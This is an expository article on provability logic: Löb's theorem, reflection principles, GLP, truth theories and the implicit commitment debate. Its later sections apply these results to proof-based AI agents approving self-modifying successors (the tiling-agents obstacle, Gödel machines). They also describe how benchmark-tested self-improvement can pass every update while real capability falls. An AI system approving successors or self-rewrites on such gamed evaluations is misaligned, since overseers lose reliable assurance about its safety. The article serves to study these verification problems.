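The theorem that a consistent T can't prove its own consistency also depends on how T expresses provability. For example, T can prove that 0 = 1 isn't provable in the sense of Rosser's predicate, which ignores a proof of A if not-A has a proof with a smaller code.

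*Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (Kurahashi, 2019) explains why every Rosser predicate violates at least one of Distribution and Internal necessitation. If a Rosser predicate satisfied both, Löb's proof would apply to it, and T couldn't prove this consistency statement. Which condition fails depends on the order in which the proofs appear. Some Rosser predicates satisfy Distribution, others satisfy Internal necessitation, and some satisfy neither. Andrzej Mostowski's simpler predicate counts any proof that isn't a proof of 0 ≠ 0. T trivially proves that 0 ≠ 0 isn't provable in this sense, but the predicate violates Distribution.

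Solomon Feferman changed the description of the axioms instead of the description of a proof. For PA, a sentence with code n counts as an axiom if it is an axiom of PA and the axioms with codes up to n are jointly consistent. This excludes no actual axiom, and PA proves this for each axiom separately, because it proves the consistency of each finite set of its axioms. *Extensional Independence* (2025) gives this as the reason Feferman's formula is a provability predicate for PA.

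With this formula, PA proves its own consistency. Any derivation of a contradiction uses finitely many axioms. Let n be the largest of their codes. Since the axiom with code n passed Feferman's test, the axioms up to n are consistent, so the contradiction can't follow from them. The argument is correct, but it would work just as well if PA's axioms were inconsistent, because Feferman's definition would then leave out the axioms that produce the contradiction, as it does in the non-standard model M.

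Feferman's predicate satisfies Necessitation and Distribution but not Internal necessitation. Its test for whether a number codes an axiom includes a consistency claim, so the test cannot be carried out mechanically. The predicate is therefore not a Σ1 formula, and the usual argument for Internal necessitation does not apply.

*Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) concludes that whether the second incompleteness theorem holds for a theory T depends on the choice of provability predicate. How consistency is expressed can also matter. For ordinary provability, "0 ≠ 0 is not provable" is equivalent in PA to "no sentence is provable together with its negation". *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) describes a Rosser predicate that Kurahashi constructed, for which T proves the first statement but not the second.

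*The Provability of Consistency* (2019) argues that Gödel's theorem only rules out a proof of the particular formula Con(PA), and that a direct proof of PA's consistency can use reasoning that PA can formalise. Even if this is right, Löb's theorem still blocks P's step from "Safe(*a*) is provable" to Safe(*a*) unless T already proves Safe(*a*).

Choosing another provability predicate doesn't let T prove its own soundness either. Let □ be any formula that satisfies Necessitation. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D that T proves equivalent to ¬□D. If T proved □D → D, it would also prove □D → ¬□D, and therefore ¬□D and D. By Necessitation, T would then prove □D as well, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore can't prove □A → A for every sentence A. The predicates of Rosser, Mostowski and Feferman all satisfy Necessitation, so PA can't prove its own soundness in any of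 these three senses, although it can prove its own consistency in each of them.

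## Statements that say a theory's proofs are sound

No consistent extension of PA proves □A → A for every sentence A, but people who trust a theory can add these sentences to it as axioms. How much they assert by doing so depends on which sentences A they include and whether they state the cases one at a time or all at once.

### Local and uniform reflection

The local reflection principle for T is the scheme □A → A, with one instance for each sentence A. The uniform reflection principle has an instance for each formula A(x) with a free number variable:

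For every number n, if T proves A(n), then A(n).

Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, define both schemes and note that the uniform one is properly stronger.

The difference matters when a report covers infinitely many cases. Suppose a machine accepts commands numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and P learns that for every n, T proves command n to be safe. Local reflection lets P conclude that each individual command is safe, but P may never reach the single sentence "every command is safe". Uniform reflection yields it in one step. Over PA, uniform reflection is equivalent to this step from "every A(n) is provable" to "every A(n) holds". Halbach (2026) cites this 1962 result of Solomon Feferman's in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*.

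Both schemes have restricted versions, in which A must be a Π1 or a Σ1 sentence. Uniform reflection for Σ1 sentences means that T is Σ1-sound. A single sentence can express this because PA can define truth for Σ1 sentences, though not for all sentences.

Even local reflection for all sentences doesn't imply Σ1-soundness. Let T be a sound extension of PA. Each instance □A → A follows in T from some true Π1 sentence. If T proves A, it proves the instance outright, and if T doesn't prove A, the true Π1 sentence ¬□A implies the instance. Suppose T plus local reflection proved that T is Σ1-sound. The proof would use finitely many instances, so T plus one true Π1 sentence B would also prove that T is Σ1-sound. By the argument used for the theory that denies PA's Σ1-soundness, T plus B would then prove its own consistency, which a sound theory can't do.

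### What consistency is enough for

If T is consistent and proves a Π1 sentence A, then A is true. The earlier argument for this, which follows the controller's run up to the step where it enters state X, also works inside T.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬A → □¬A | ¬A is a Σ1 sentence |
| 2 | (□A ∧ □¬A) → □⊥ | Necessitation, Distribution |
| 3 | (□A ∧ ¬A) → □⊥ | lines 1 and 2 |
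| 4 | ¬□⊥ → (□A → A) | line 3 and propositional logic |

By line 4, Con(T) implies reflection for A. Conversely, reflection for Π1 sentences implies Con(T), because 0 = 1 is a Π1 sentence and reflection for it is Con(T). The argument in the table also holds when A has a free variable, so for Π1 sentences uniform reflection is no stronger than local reflection. Colclough (2024), in *Components of arithmetic theory acceptance*, accordingly treats Con(PA) as equivalent to the claim that all Π1 theorems of PA are true.

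If A is a Σ1 sentence, then ¬A is a Π1 sentence and line 1 can fail. PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is the standard example of a consistent theory that proves a false Σ1 sentence. Adding Con(T) to T isn't enough to prove T's Σ1-soundness either. Reflection for the Σ1 sentence □⊥ is □□⊥ → □⊥. If T plus Con(T) proved this, it would also prove ¬□□⊥, because it refutes □⊥. But ¬□□⊥ means that T doesn't refute Con(T), so T plus Con(T) would prove its own consistency.

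More complicated claims put both "for every" and "there is" in front of a mechanical check. A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that the check succeeds", and a Σ2 sentence has the form "there is an x such that for every y the check succeeds". If T is Σ1-sound, every Π2 sentence it proves is also true. For example, if T proves that a motor eventually stops after every command, it proves this for each particular command, and each of those sentences is Σ1 and therefore true.

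| Claim that T proves | Form | What makes the claim true |
|---|---|---|
| The controller never enters state X | Π1 | T is consistent |
| After every command, the motor stops within 1,000 steps | Π1 | T is consistent |
| After this command, the motor eventually stops | Σ1 | T is Σ1-sound |
| After every command, the motor eventually stops | Π2 | T is Σ1-sound |
| The motor eventually stays off | Σ2 | T proves no false Σ2 sentence |

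A designer who wants to assume as little as possible about the theory can therefore set a deadline, which most equipment needs anyway. The theory only has to be consistent for its proof that a system stops within 1,000 steps to be trusted, but it has to be Σ1-sound if the proof says only that the system stops eventually.

### PA and its finite fragments

Every proof in PA uses only finitely many of its axioms, and for each finite set F of them, PA proves that F is consistent.

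PA proves that F is consistent by using partial definitions of truth, which it has for sentences with up to any fixed number of quantifier alternations. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) uses such definitions, with truth for Πn sentences defined by a Πn formula. PA first shows that any proof of a contradiction from F could be rewritten so that no line exceeds some fixed level of complexity. It then uses the truth definition for that level to show that the axioms in F are true and that each step preserves truth. By induction, every line is true. Since 0 = 1 isn't true, F doesn't prove it.

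PA even proves local reflection for F, which consists of the statements "if F proves A, then A" for every sentence A. The same method works in PA plus ¬A, which therefore proves that F plus ¬A is consistent. So PA proves that if A is false, then F doesn't prove A.

This gives P a limited way to trust an assistant. Suppose P reasons in PA and the assistant reports that it has proved Safe(*a*) using only axioms from F. P can conclude Safe(*a*) without seeing the proof. If the assistant reports only that it has a proof in PA, P can't, because it doesn't know which fragment to reason about. (Some proposals for self-modifying agents exploit this by giving each successor a weaker theory than the last.)

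PA can prove that each of its finite fragments is consistent, but these proofs don't add up to a proof that PA is consistent. Let F_n consist of PA's first n axioms. PA proves Con(F_n) for each particular n, and it also proves the general statement that for every n, PA proves Con(F_n). But it can't prove that for every n, F_n is consistent, because this is equivalent to Con(PA). Larger fragments need more complex definitions of truth, so no single proof works for all of them. The missing step, from "Con(F_n) is provable for every n" to "Con(F_n) holds for every n", is an instance of uniform reflection.

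The fragments of PA can themselves be seen as expressing trust in a weaker theory. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* cites a theorem by Daniel Leivant that matches these fragments with restricted reflection principles over primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a weak theory often taken to capture Hilbert's elementary reasoning. Someone who accepts all of PA's induction axioms has in effect accepted that PRA is sound.

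### Adding consistency again and again

If T can't prove Con(T), one can add it as an axiom. The new theory, T plus Con(T), can't prove its own consistency either, so one can add that too. If T is stage 0, each later stage is the previous stage plus the statement that the previous stage is consistent. When T is PA, stage 1 is the theory PA+1 that PrudentBot uses. In modal notation, stage 1 adds ¬□⊥, stage 2 adds ¬□□⊥, and stage n adds ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ means n boxes in a row.

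Combining all the finite stages gives stage ω, which also can't prove its own consistency. Stage ω+1 adds the statement that stage ω is consistent, and the process continues along the ordinals, which number positions in a sequence even after all the finite positions. Turing studied such progressions in 1939, and Feferman extended them to stronger reflection principles. Łełyk and Nicolai define the version for uniform reflection similarly. Each successor stage adds uniform reflection for the stage before it, and each limit stage combines all earlier stages.

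Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence A there is a progression whose stage ω+1 proves A. That sounds as if it overcame incompleteness, but the trick lies in how one describes stage ω to the theory. A finite description of an infinite list of axioms is a program that produces them, and different programs can produce the same list. Let S be T plus the axioms that the following program lists:

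1. At step n, check whether any number up to n is a counterexample to A.
2. If there is none, add the statement that stage n is consistent.
3. If there is one, add Con(S).

The program refers to its own list of axioms, which the diagonal lemma allows. Since A is true, the program never finds a counterexample, and S is stage ω. The next stage, S plus Con(S), proves A, because if A were false, S would have Con(S) as an axiom. S would then prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent, contradicting Con(S).

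Consistency has not helped anyone discover that A is true. If A is "the controller never enters state X", the designers could give P a stage-(ω+1) theory that proves A in a few lines. But to know that the theory is acceptable, they would have to know that the program for S lists the axioms of stage ω, which requires knowing that the controller never enters state X. Feferman showed in 1962 that progressions based on uniform reflection can prove every true arithmetical sentence, but this also depends heavily on the choice of descriptions. He later studied autonomous progressions, in which one may move to a later stage only after an earlier one has proved that the later stage's description is of the right kind.

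Repeatedly adding consistency statements also doesn't prove Σ1-soundness. Each statement that a sound stage is consistent is a true Π1 sentence, and no collection of true Π1 sentences, added to a sound theory T, proves that T is Σ1-sound. A designer could add a million consistency statements and still have no basis for trusting T when it proves that a motor eventually stops.

### GLP, a logic with many boxes

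Giorgi Japaridze introduced GLP, a modal logic for this hierarchy, in 1986. It has infinitely many boxes [0], [1], [2], .... [0]A means that T proves A. For n > 0, [n]A means that A is provable in T with all true Πn sentences as additional axioms. Only [0] describes a proof search that P could carry out, because no program can list all true Π1 sentences. The stronger boxes are useful for comparing statements about T.

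The diamond ⟨n⟩A abbreviates ¬[n]¬A, which means that A is consistent with the axioms of level n. The formula ⟨0⟩⊤ is Con(T), and ⟨1⟩⊤ means that T is consistent with all true Π1 sentences, or equivalently that T proves no false Σ1 sentence. In general, ⟨n⟩⊤ means that all Σn theorems of T are true. Together, the sentences ⟨n⟩⊤ for all n are equivalent to uniform reflection.

Each box obeys the laws of GL, and two further axioms connect the levels:

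- [n]A → [n+1]A
- ⟨n⟩A → [n+1]⟨n⟩A

The first holds because each level has all the axioms of the level below. When n = 0, the second holds because if A is consistent with T, then "A is consistent with T" is a true Π1 sentence and therefore an axiom of level 1. So level 1 proves every true statement that a sentence is unprovable in T, although T itself can't prove any such statement.

These axioms imply that Σ1-soundness is stronger than any finite number of consistency statements. Assume ⟨1⟩⊤. The first axiom gives ⟨0⟩⊤, and the second then gives [1]⟨0⟩⊤. Level 1 is consistent and proves ⟨0⟩⊤, so ⟨1⟩⟨0⟩⊤ holds, and hence ⟨0⟩⟨0⟩⊤. This last formula means that T plus Con(T) is consistent. Repeating the argument gives the consistency of every later finite stage.

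GLP is harder to work with than GL. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, even its version with two boxes doesn't correspond to any class of diagrams. Such diagrams would have a separate kind of arrow for each box. The first axiom requires every 1-arrow to run alongside a 0-arrow, and the second requires that if w has a 1-arrow to y and a 0-arrow to x, then y has a 0-arrow to x. If w has a 1-arrow to y, it also has a 0-arrow to y, so taking y for x gives y a 0-arrow to itself, which GL forbids. There can therefore be no 1-arrows, and [1]⊥ would be true in every diagram, although GLP doesn't prove it. Logicians use topological spaces instead. Deciding whether a formula is provable is PSPACE-complete for both GL and GLP, but for GLP this holds even when the formulas have no letters.

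### Tarski's theorem and theories of truth

None of these schemes states in one sentence that everything T proves is true. The global reflection principle would do so, since it states that for every sentence x, if T proves x, then x is true. But it needs a truth predicate, and by Tarski's theorem the language of arithmetic cannot define one for its own sentences. Suppose a formula True(x) of that language satisfied True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L equivalent to ¬True(⌜L⌝). By assumption, True(⌜L⌝) is equivalent to L, so L would be equivalent to its own negation.

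One can add a new symbol True to the language instead, with axioms that describe how it works for arithmetical sentences. Łełyk and Nicolai list the usual ones, which define a theory called CT⁻:

- A sentence without connectives or quantifiers, such as 1 + 1 = 2, is true exactly when the numbers stand in the relation it states.
- ¬A is true exactly when A isn't.
- A ∧ B is true exactly when A and B both are.
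- "For every x, A(x)" is true exactly when A(n) is true for every number n.

CT⁻ over PA proves no arithmetical sentence that PA doesn't already prove, so it can't prove Con(PA). It has a truth predicate, True, but lacks induction for formulas that contain it. CT adds this induction, so it can carry out the usual soundness argument by induction on the lines of a proof. CT therefore proves global reflection for PA, as Halbach points out.

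Much less induction is enough to prove that truth is closed under proofs. *Tarskian truth theories over set theory* (2026) describes results about CT₀, which proves this but allows induction for formulas containing True only if their quantifiers are bounded. Henryk Kotlarski proved that the arithmetical consequences of CT₀ are exactly those of PA with uniform reflection added at every finite stage.

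If P reasons in CT and its assistant reasons in PA, P can act on the report that PA proves Safe(*a*). If the assistant also reasons in CT, P has the original problem again. CT's symbol True applies only to arithmetical sentences, not to sentences that contain True, and CT can't prove its own consistency. Proving that CT's theorems are true requires another truth predicate, for the language that includes True, and the theory with both predicates has the same problem. Each new predicate gives more than a round of uniform reflection. According to Halbach, autonomous progressions based on PA go up to an ordinal called Γ₀ with truth, much further than with uniform reflection.

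Some theories let the truth predicate apply to sentences that contain it, but this may not be enough to avoid the hierarchy. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) discusses testing whether a theory of truth is compatible with its own soundness. FS and KF, two well-known theories of this type in classical logic, fail the test. FS is consistent, but for some formula A(x) it proves A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, and also proves that some number doesn't satisfy A(x). Uniform reflection for FS would turn the separate cases into "every number satisfies A(x)", which contradicts the other theorem. Adding the claim that FS is sound would therefore make the theory inconsistent.

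### Does accepting a theory commit one to its soundness?

It seems that anyone who relies on PA should care whether it is consistent. Feferman held that the acceptability of the stronger theories in a progression is already implicit in accepting the starting theory. Walter Dean, who criticised this idea, called it the implicit commitment thesis. In his statement of it, roughly, anyone who accepts a theory's axioms is also committed to certain statements in its language that the axioms don't imply. If the thesis is right, P's designers could claim that in choosing PA they also accepted its soundness.

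Łełyk and Nicolai derive such a commitment from two modest-looking assumptions. The first is that if a simple mechanical procedure turns every proof in one theory into a proof in another, then accepting the second theory brings all the commitments of the first. The second is that if every numerical instance of a formula is an axiom, and a weak theory can verify this, then one is committed to the corresponding sentence "for every x". For any formula A(x) and particular numbers m and n, T proves "if m codes a proof of A(n), then A(n)", because T proves A(n) if m codes such a proof, and otherwise T can calculate that it doesn't. Nogina (2014), in *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic*, likewise observes that PA proves reflection about explicit proofs, but not local reflection. Adding these sentences for all m and n to T's axioms leaves its theorems unchanged, so by the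 first assumption the commitments don't change either. By the second assumption, they include the generalisation over m and n, which is uniform reflection for A(x).

The derivation is valid and shows how little one has to grant to reach its conclusion, but someone who rejects the conclusion can reject the second assumption. That assumption goes from "every instance is an axiom" to "every instance holds" in a single sentence, which resembles the step that uniform reflection allows.

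Brauer's *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (2022) argues from certainty instead. Someone is mathematically certain of a sentence when they have no mathematical grounds for doubting it. Suppose a person is certain of T's axioms but has grounds for doubting □A → A. Then there must be a plausible scenario in which T proves A and A is false. At least one axiom would be false in that scenario, which certainty about the axioms rules out. So anyone certain of the axioms is also in a position to be certain of local reflection. The same reasoning applies to T plus local reflection, and so on. Brauer concludes that nobody can write down a mechanically recognisable list of axioms and be mathematically certain that it yields exactly the mathematically certain sentences.

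The argument depends on the premise that nothing false follows from true axioms. Hardly anyone would deny this, but PA can't prove it, since together with PA's axioms it would give □A → A for every A. The argument also requires full certainty. As Brauer concedes, if ordinary justification were enough, nobody could be justified in believing an inconsistent theory, and people plainly have been. Gottlob Frege, for example, had reasons for his axioms before Bertrand Russell found the contradiction in them.

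Dean objects that some theories are "epistemically stable", meaning that there is a coherent reason for accepting them that doesn't oblige one to accept anything beyond their theorems. One of his examples is William Tait's account of finitism, on which the acceptable theorems of arithmetic are those of PRA. The other is Daniel Isaacson's view that PA captures all the truths one can perceive directly from a grasp of the natural numbers. Isaacson excludes Gödel's sentence G because seeing that it's true also requires the concept of provability in PA and the knowledge that PA is consistent.

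On finitism, Brauer answers that Tait's finitist accepts each axiom of PRA but has no general concept of a function, and so can't recognise PRA as a whole. Someone who can't recognise a theory as a whole can't be committed to a claim about all its proofs. On Isaacson's view, Brauer makes a partial concession. A clever animal might grasp PA's axioms and reason with them without having the general concept of a proof, and it would have no commitment to reflection. The thesis still holds for anyone who has the concept. This seems right, and it makes the commitment depend on more than PA. The commitment is also of no use to P, which acts only on theorems of T. P's designers may be committed to T's soundness, but P can't derive anything from their commitment unless they add an axiom asserting that T is sound.

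Nicolai and Piazza (2019), in *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories*, try to reconcile the thesis with Dean's examples. They argue that accepting a theory always commits one to a "semantic core", a theory of truth much like CT⁻, and that further commitments depend on one's reasons for accepting the theory. The semantic core proves no new arithmetical sentences, so a follower of Isaacson can accept it. Colclough develops the idea by allowing commitments outside the theory's own language, though he doubts that everyone who accepts a theory must accept the same core. However well this settles the philosophical conflict, it doesn't help P. A truth theory that avoids Dean's objection by proving no new arithmetical sentences doesn't let P infer Safe(*a*) from "Safe(*a*) is provable" unless T already proves Safe(*a*).

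Another worry is that the thesis also applies to unsound theories. Someone who accepts PA plus "PA is inconsistent" would be committed to that theory's consistency, which the theory refutes. Dean avoids this case by restricting the thesis to theories that meet a condition stronger than consistency. Halbach doesn't restrict it, because someone who accepts a theory must be able to tell whether the thesis applies to it, and we can't generally tell by inspection whether a theory is consistent or sound. He concludes that we should check the whole progression of reflection principles for consistency, as well as the starting theory. If the progression ends in a contradiction, something was wrong with accepting its first stage. The theory may still be unsound even if no contradiction appears, so a commitment to its soundness isn't evidence that it is sound.

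Leon Horsten, in *On Reflection* (2021), allows for this by separating warrant from justification. Reflecting on a theory one already accepts can make it reasonable to believe that the theory is consistent, without justifying that belief. Halbach objects that in any logic exam he "will not accept Leon's trick instead of an inductive soundness proof". He considers such proofs more than a formality because people have made bad mistakes even in formulating the rules of logic.

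Philosophers disagree about whether a soundness proof gives someone a new reason to trust a theory. CT's proof that PA is sound uses all of PA's axioms, including the induction axioms that a sceptic would question. Zicchetti (2023), in *Soundness arguments and transmission*, connects the issue to a debate about perception. Conservatives hold that one needs independent justification for trusting a source before relying on it, and on their view the soundness argument can't persuade anyone who lacks that justification. Liberals deny the requirement, so they can accept that the argument persuades such a person. Heck (2025), in *Truth, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, rejects the usual arguments for implicit commitment and suggests reading soundness proofs as explanations of why reflection principles are true, not as attempts to justify them. On that reading, CT's proof would explain to P's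 designers why PA's theorems are reliable if PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers, but the designers would still have to defend the axioms.

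## Why a proof-based agent cannot vouch for a successor

P can act on an assistant's report once it has checked the assistant's proof. A program that acts on its own poses a harder problem, because P must decide whether to build it before the program has proved anything. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff modeled this decision in their 2013 work on self-modifying AI.

An agent in their model has a goal, written as a logical sentence, and takes an action only if it proves in T that the action achieves the goal or if the action has no consequence. One possible action is to build another agent that follows the same rule. When each agent approves a successor much like itself, the design repeats like tiles on a floor, hence the name "tiling agents". P fits the model if its goal is that the controller never enters state X. P might build an agent P′ that, like P, performs an action b whenever it finds a proof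 of Safe(b) in T.

According to the paper's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the model uses proofs because an AI that rewrites itself many times must avoid an independent chance of catastrophe at each rewrite. With a one-in-a-thousand risk per rewrite, for example, it would have only about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand rewrites. Statistical testing leaves some risk of this kind, but a proof adds none if the axioms are true. The announcement also assumes that early self-modification will take place inside a computer chip, which is predictable enough for proofs.

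### The line that needs reflection

Building P′ is itself an action, so P needs a proof in T of Safe(build P′). Suppose that building P′ is safe as long as every action P′ performs is safe. The natural argument is then:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P′ performs b → □Safe(b) | P′ acts only on proofs in T |
| 2 | □Safe(b) → Safe(b) | **if P′ proves it, it is so** |
| 3 | P′ performs b → Safe(b) | lines 1 and 2 |
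| 4 | for every b, if P′ performs b, then Safe(b) | line 3, for all actions |
| 5 | Safe(build P′) | line 4 and the assumption about P′ |

P can establish line 1 by reading the code of P′. Line 2 is an instance of reflection, and by Löb's theorem T proves it only for actions that T already proves safe. P therefore cannot establish line 2 for any other action, including the dangerous ones, for which it most needs assurance about P′.

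T can't prove line 3 any other way. P′ performs every action that it proves safe, so T also proves the converse of line 1, which together with line 3 would give line 2. A single available action that T doesn't prove safe blocks the approval. Even an action that T proves unsafe blocks it, because T can't prove that P′ will never find a proof that the action is safe.

If T is sound, P′ is harmless, but P can't prove it. P also can't prove that leaving itself switched on is safe, because its future self, like P′, will act on proofs in T.

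### Approving moves that nobody can foresee

P could avoid line 2 by working out in advance what P′ will do. If P could prove that P′ will perform only three particular actions, and that each is safe, it could derive line 4 without any general claim about T, but it would have to do all of its successor's reasoning itself.

*Vingean reflection*, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, means reasoning about a successor whose individual decisions one can't predict. People do this when they build a chess program that plays better than they do. They expect it to win but can't predict its moves, because if they could, they would play just as well themselves. In the tiling model, P may prove statements about all the actions of P′ at once, for example that P′ starts its motors only when its checker has accepted a proof, but P may not rely on predicting each action. The table follows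 this pattern, since the code of P′ gives line 1 for every b and line 4 covers every b.

P can avoid this difficulty by limiting P′ to proofs of at most k symbols, but only with a lot of computation. Line 2 then becomes □ₖSafe(b) → Safe(b), which T proves for each particular k and b. The straightforward way to prove it is to check all proofs up to that length, which is the search P would be building P′ to do.

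### Successors with weaker theories

An agent P that reasons in a theory T can approve a successor that reasons in another theory S, provided T proves "if S proves Safe(b), then Safe(b)" for every b. Peano arithmetic (PA) proves this when S consists of finitely many of PA's axioms. PA plus uniform reflection for PA proves it when S is PA itself.

If T proves reflection for S for all sentences, then S must be weaker than T. Whenever S proves a sentence A, T can prove that S proves A and then infer A by reflection, so T proves everything that S proves. T also proves Con(S), which S can't prove if S is consistent.

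Take PA as stage 0 and let each later stage add uniform reflection for the stage before it. An agent at stage 3 can approve a successor at stage 2, which can approve one at stage 1, which can approve one that reasons in PA. That agent can still approve a successor limited to a finite fragment of PA, and so on down to theories too weak to be useful. Starting higher doesn't prevent this. An agent at stage ω has infinitely many stages below it, but its successor has to be at some particular finite stage, and from there the countdown is finite. The same happens from any starting ordinal, because every descending sequence of ordinals ends. (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found contrived theories that avoid the countdown, with peculiar side effects.)

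The successor also loses some abilities at each step down. For example, a device that searches PA's proofs for a proof of 0 = 1, and enters state X if it finds one, is safe because PA is consistent. An agent at stage 1 can prove this and switch the device on, but its successor, reasoning in PA, can't prove it and so never switches the device on. Each generation can prove less than the one before, even though self-improvement was supposed to produce more capable agents.

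In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) says that an agent can prove its successor's theory consistent only if that theory proves a proper subset of what the agent's own theory proves. This isn't quite right, because PA+1 proves the consistency of PA plus "PA is inconsistent", although the two theories contradict each other. Consistency is enough to guarantee that any Π1 safety claims the successor proves are true, so an agent that reasons in PA+1 could correctly approve a successor with this false axiom for claims of that form. The subset condition does hold when the agent's theory proves reflection for the successor's theory without restriction.

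### Weaver's four cases

P's designers could instead keep its theory and widen its rule for acting, so that whenever a proof of A permits an action, a proof of □A permits it too. Weaver tests this proposal on four situations, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

| What P knows | What P needs | Does the wider rule help? |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant has proved A in T | A | yes |
| A has a proof in T, but one too long to write out | A | yes |
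| For every n, A(n) is provable | for every n, A(n) | no |
| A ∨ □A | A | no |

In the second case, P may have a short proof that a certain program would eventually print a proof of A. The printed proof could be astronomically long, so under the original rule P can't act on the short proof. The obstacle in both this case and the assistant's report is practical, because if T is Σ1-sound and proves □A, a proof of A exists and P would find it given enough time.

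The wider rule makes P's safety depend on a stronger property of T. Suppose the designers mistakenly choose PA plus "PA is inconsistent" as T. Under the original rule, P would still perform only safe actions, as long as the safety claims are Π1. But this theory proves its own inconsistency, so it also proves that every sentence is provable in it, and the wider rule would therefore permit P to do anything.

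The third case arises when A(n) means "command n is safe" and P must prove that all commands are safe before it may act. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some theory could always infer the general claim from "every instance is provable". Weaver proves that no consistent theory that contains PA and has mechanically recognisable axioms can do this.

Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can prove that, for every n, A(n) is provable in T. There are two cases. If n doesn't code such a proof, a finite calculation confirms this, so A(n) is provable. If n does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). If T could always infer "A(n) is true for every n" from "A(n) is provable for every n", it would prove that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. That would be a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out if T is consistent.

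For the same A(n), the wider rule would require T to prove that Con(T) is provable. That claim is a false Σ1 sentence, so a Σ1-sound theory can't prove it, and giving P more time doesn't help.

In the fourth case, which Weaver credits to a suggestion by Cameron Freer, P can be unable to act even though T proves A ∨ □A. P ought to be able to act, because either A is true, or A is provable and therefore true. Con(T) is a counterexample. T proves Con(T) ∨ □Con(T), since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. But if T is Σ1-sound, it doesn't prove Con(T), □Con(T), or Con(T) with any larger number of boxes in front. A device that searches T's proofs for a contradiction and enters state X if it finds one would therefore stay off, even if P accepted a proof of Safe(*a*) with any number of boxes in front.

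Deleting the boxes before applying the rule would be worse. PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Without the two references to proof, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false. Weaver concludes that the rule needs a more principled extension and proposes one based on a notion of assertibility.

The wider rule doesn't let P approve P′ either. From line 1, P knows that each action P′ performs is provably safe. In this statement, as in the third case, the box is inside "for every b", but the rule requires a proof that Safe(build P′) is provable.

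### From the Gödel machine to testing

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, first proposed in 2003, is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. Hibbard describes it as having two parts, one of which deals with the environment and can be an ordinary decision procedure. The other searches for a replacement program together with a proof that switching to it will yield more expected reward, up to some final time, than continuing with the current program. When the search succeeds, the machine switches. Schmidhuber proved that such a switch is globally optimal, meaning that the machine couldn't have done better by continuing to search.

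That guarantee assumes that the machine's theory is sound. The Löbian obstacle may also return whenever the value of a rewrite depends on what the new program will later prove. The machine can avoid this problem with a faster sorting routine by proving facts about the routine directly, but the problem arises with a new proof searcher if the argument for adopting it is that its future discoveries will be correct.

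Proof-based rewriting is also overcautious for a reason unrelated to Löb's theorem. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) score a program 1 if it halts with output 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. Proving that a new program improves on an old one requires proving that the old one never outputs 1, a Π1 claim. A program can list everything that a fixed theory proves, but no program can list all the true claims of this kind, so a sound proof requirement misses infinitely many real improvements.

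More recent systems have dropped the proof requirement. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) rewrites the code that organises a language model's work, keeps an archive of agents, and judges them by external benchmarks. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how well all of an agent's descendants will do. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. None of these methods has to prove that a successor's proofs are true, so the obstacle doesn't arise.

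Moser and colleagues use a small construction to show that testing fails in a different way. Their benchmark has 100 tasks with a time limit. The first program can solve all 100 tasks, but too slowly to score on any of them. Each update makes the program solve one more task within the limit but lose the ability to solve another. After 50 updates, the benchmark score has risen from 0 to 50, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 100 to 50. Every update passed the test, and the failure required no adversary or self-reference. A longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend periodically re-evaluating with a larger budget. The tiling model was meant to rule out this kind of harm, which builds up over many approved changes.

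### Does the obstacle matter for learned systems?

Hibbard objects that AI succeeded only after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning, and he cites Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter, who criticize logical reasoning as far less efficient in the real world. He also calls logical certainty an illusion. A proof about the environment depends on assumed probabilities for future observations and on the assumption that the agent's memory is reliable, so he considers it no more dependable than a statistical calculation.

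The objection is correct about Löb's theorem, which applies to theories that satisfy conditions such as Necessitation and Distribution. The outputs of a neural network don't form such a theory. A learned system that chooses the action with the best estimated result never uses line 2, and nothing in logic prevents it from building a copy of itself, but it also has no proof that the copy is safe.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff concede in their announcement that the model is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". They compare it to an imaginary chess player with infinite computing power. Knowing how such a player would work is a long way from building Deep Blue, but someone who couldn't describe it would have no hope of building a player with limited computing power. They admit that the analogy may not hold for self-modifying AI.

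One commenter on the announcement asked why the model was more relevant than modelling a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own weights, and thought there might be ten billion equally plausible models. Someone defending the paper replied that a definite model at least lets people state what it can't do. For example, the model separates a part that suggests actions from a part that verifies them. New axioms never invalidate a proof, but new evidence can overturn a probable conclusion, so this separation doesn't carry over to agents that maximise expected utility. It was also pointed out in the discussion that nobody had claimed one must solve the problem to build a general AI.

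That reply doesn't answer the critic's question about priorities, but another commenter gave a better reason to take the underlying problem seriously. A sophisticated agent may gather information because it expects to make better decisions with it later. It then relies on its own future reasoning, whether or not it uses proofs, and one can ask what justifies that reliance.

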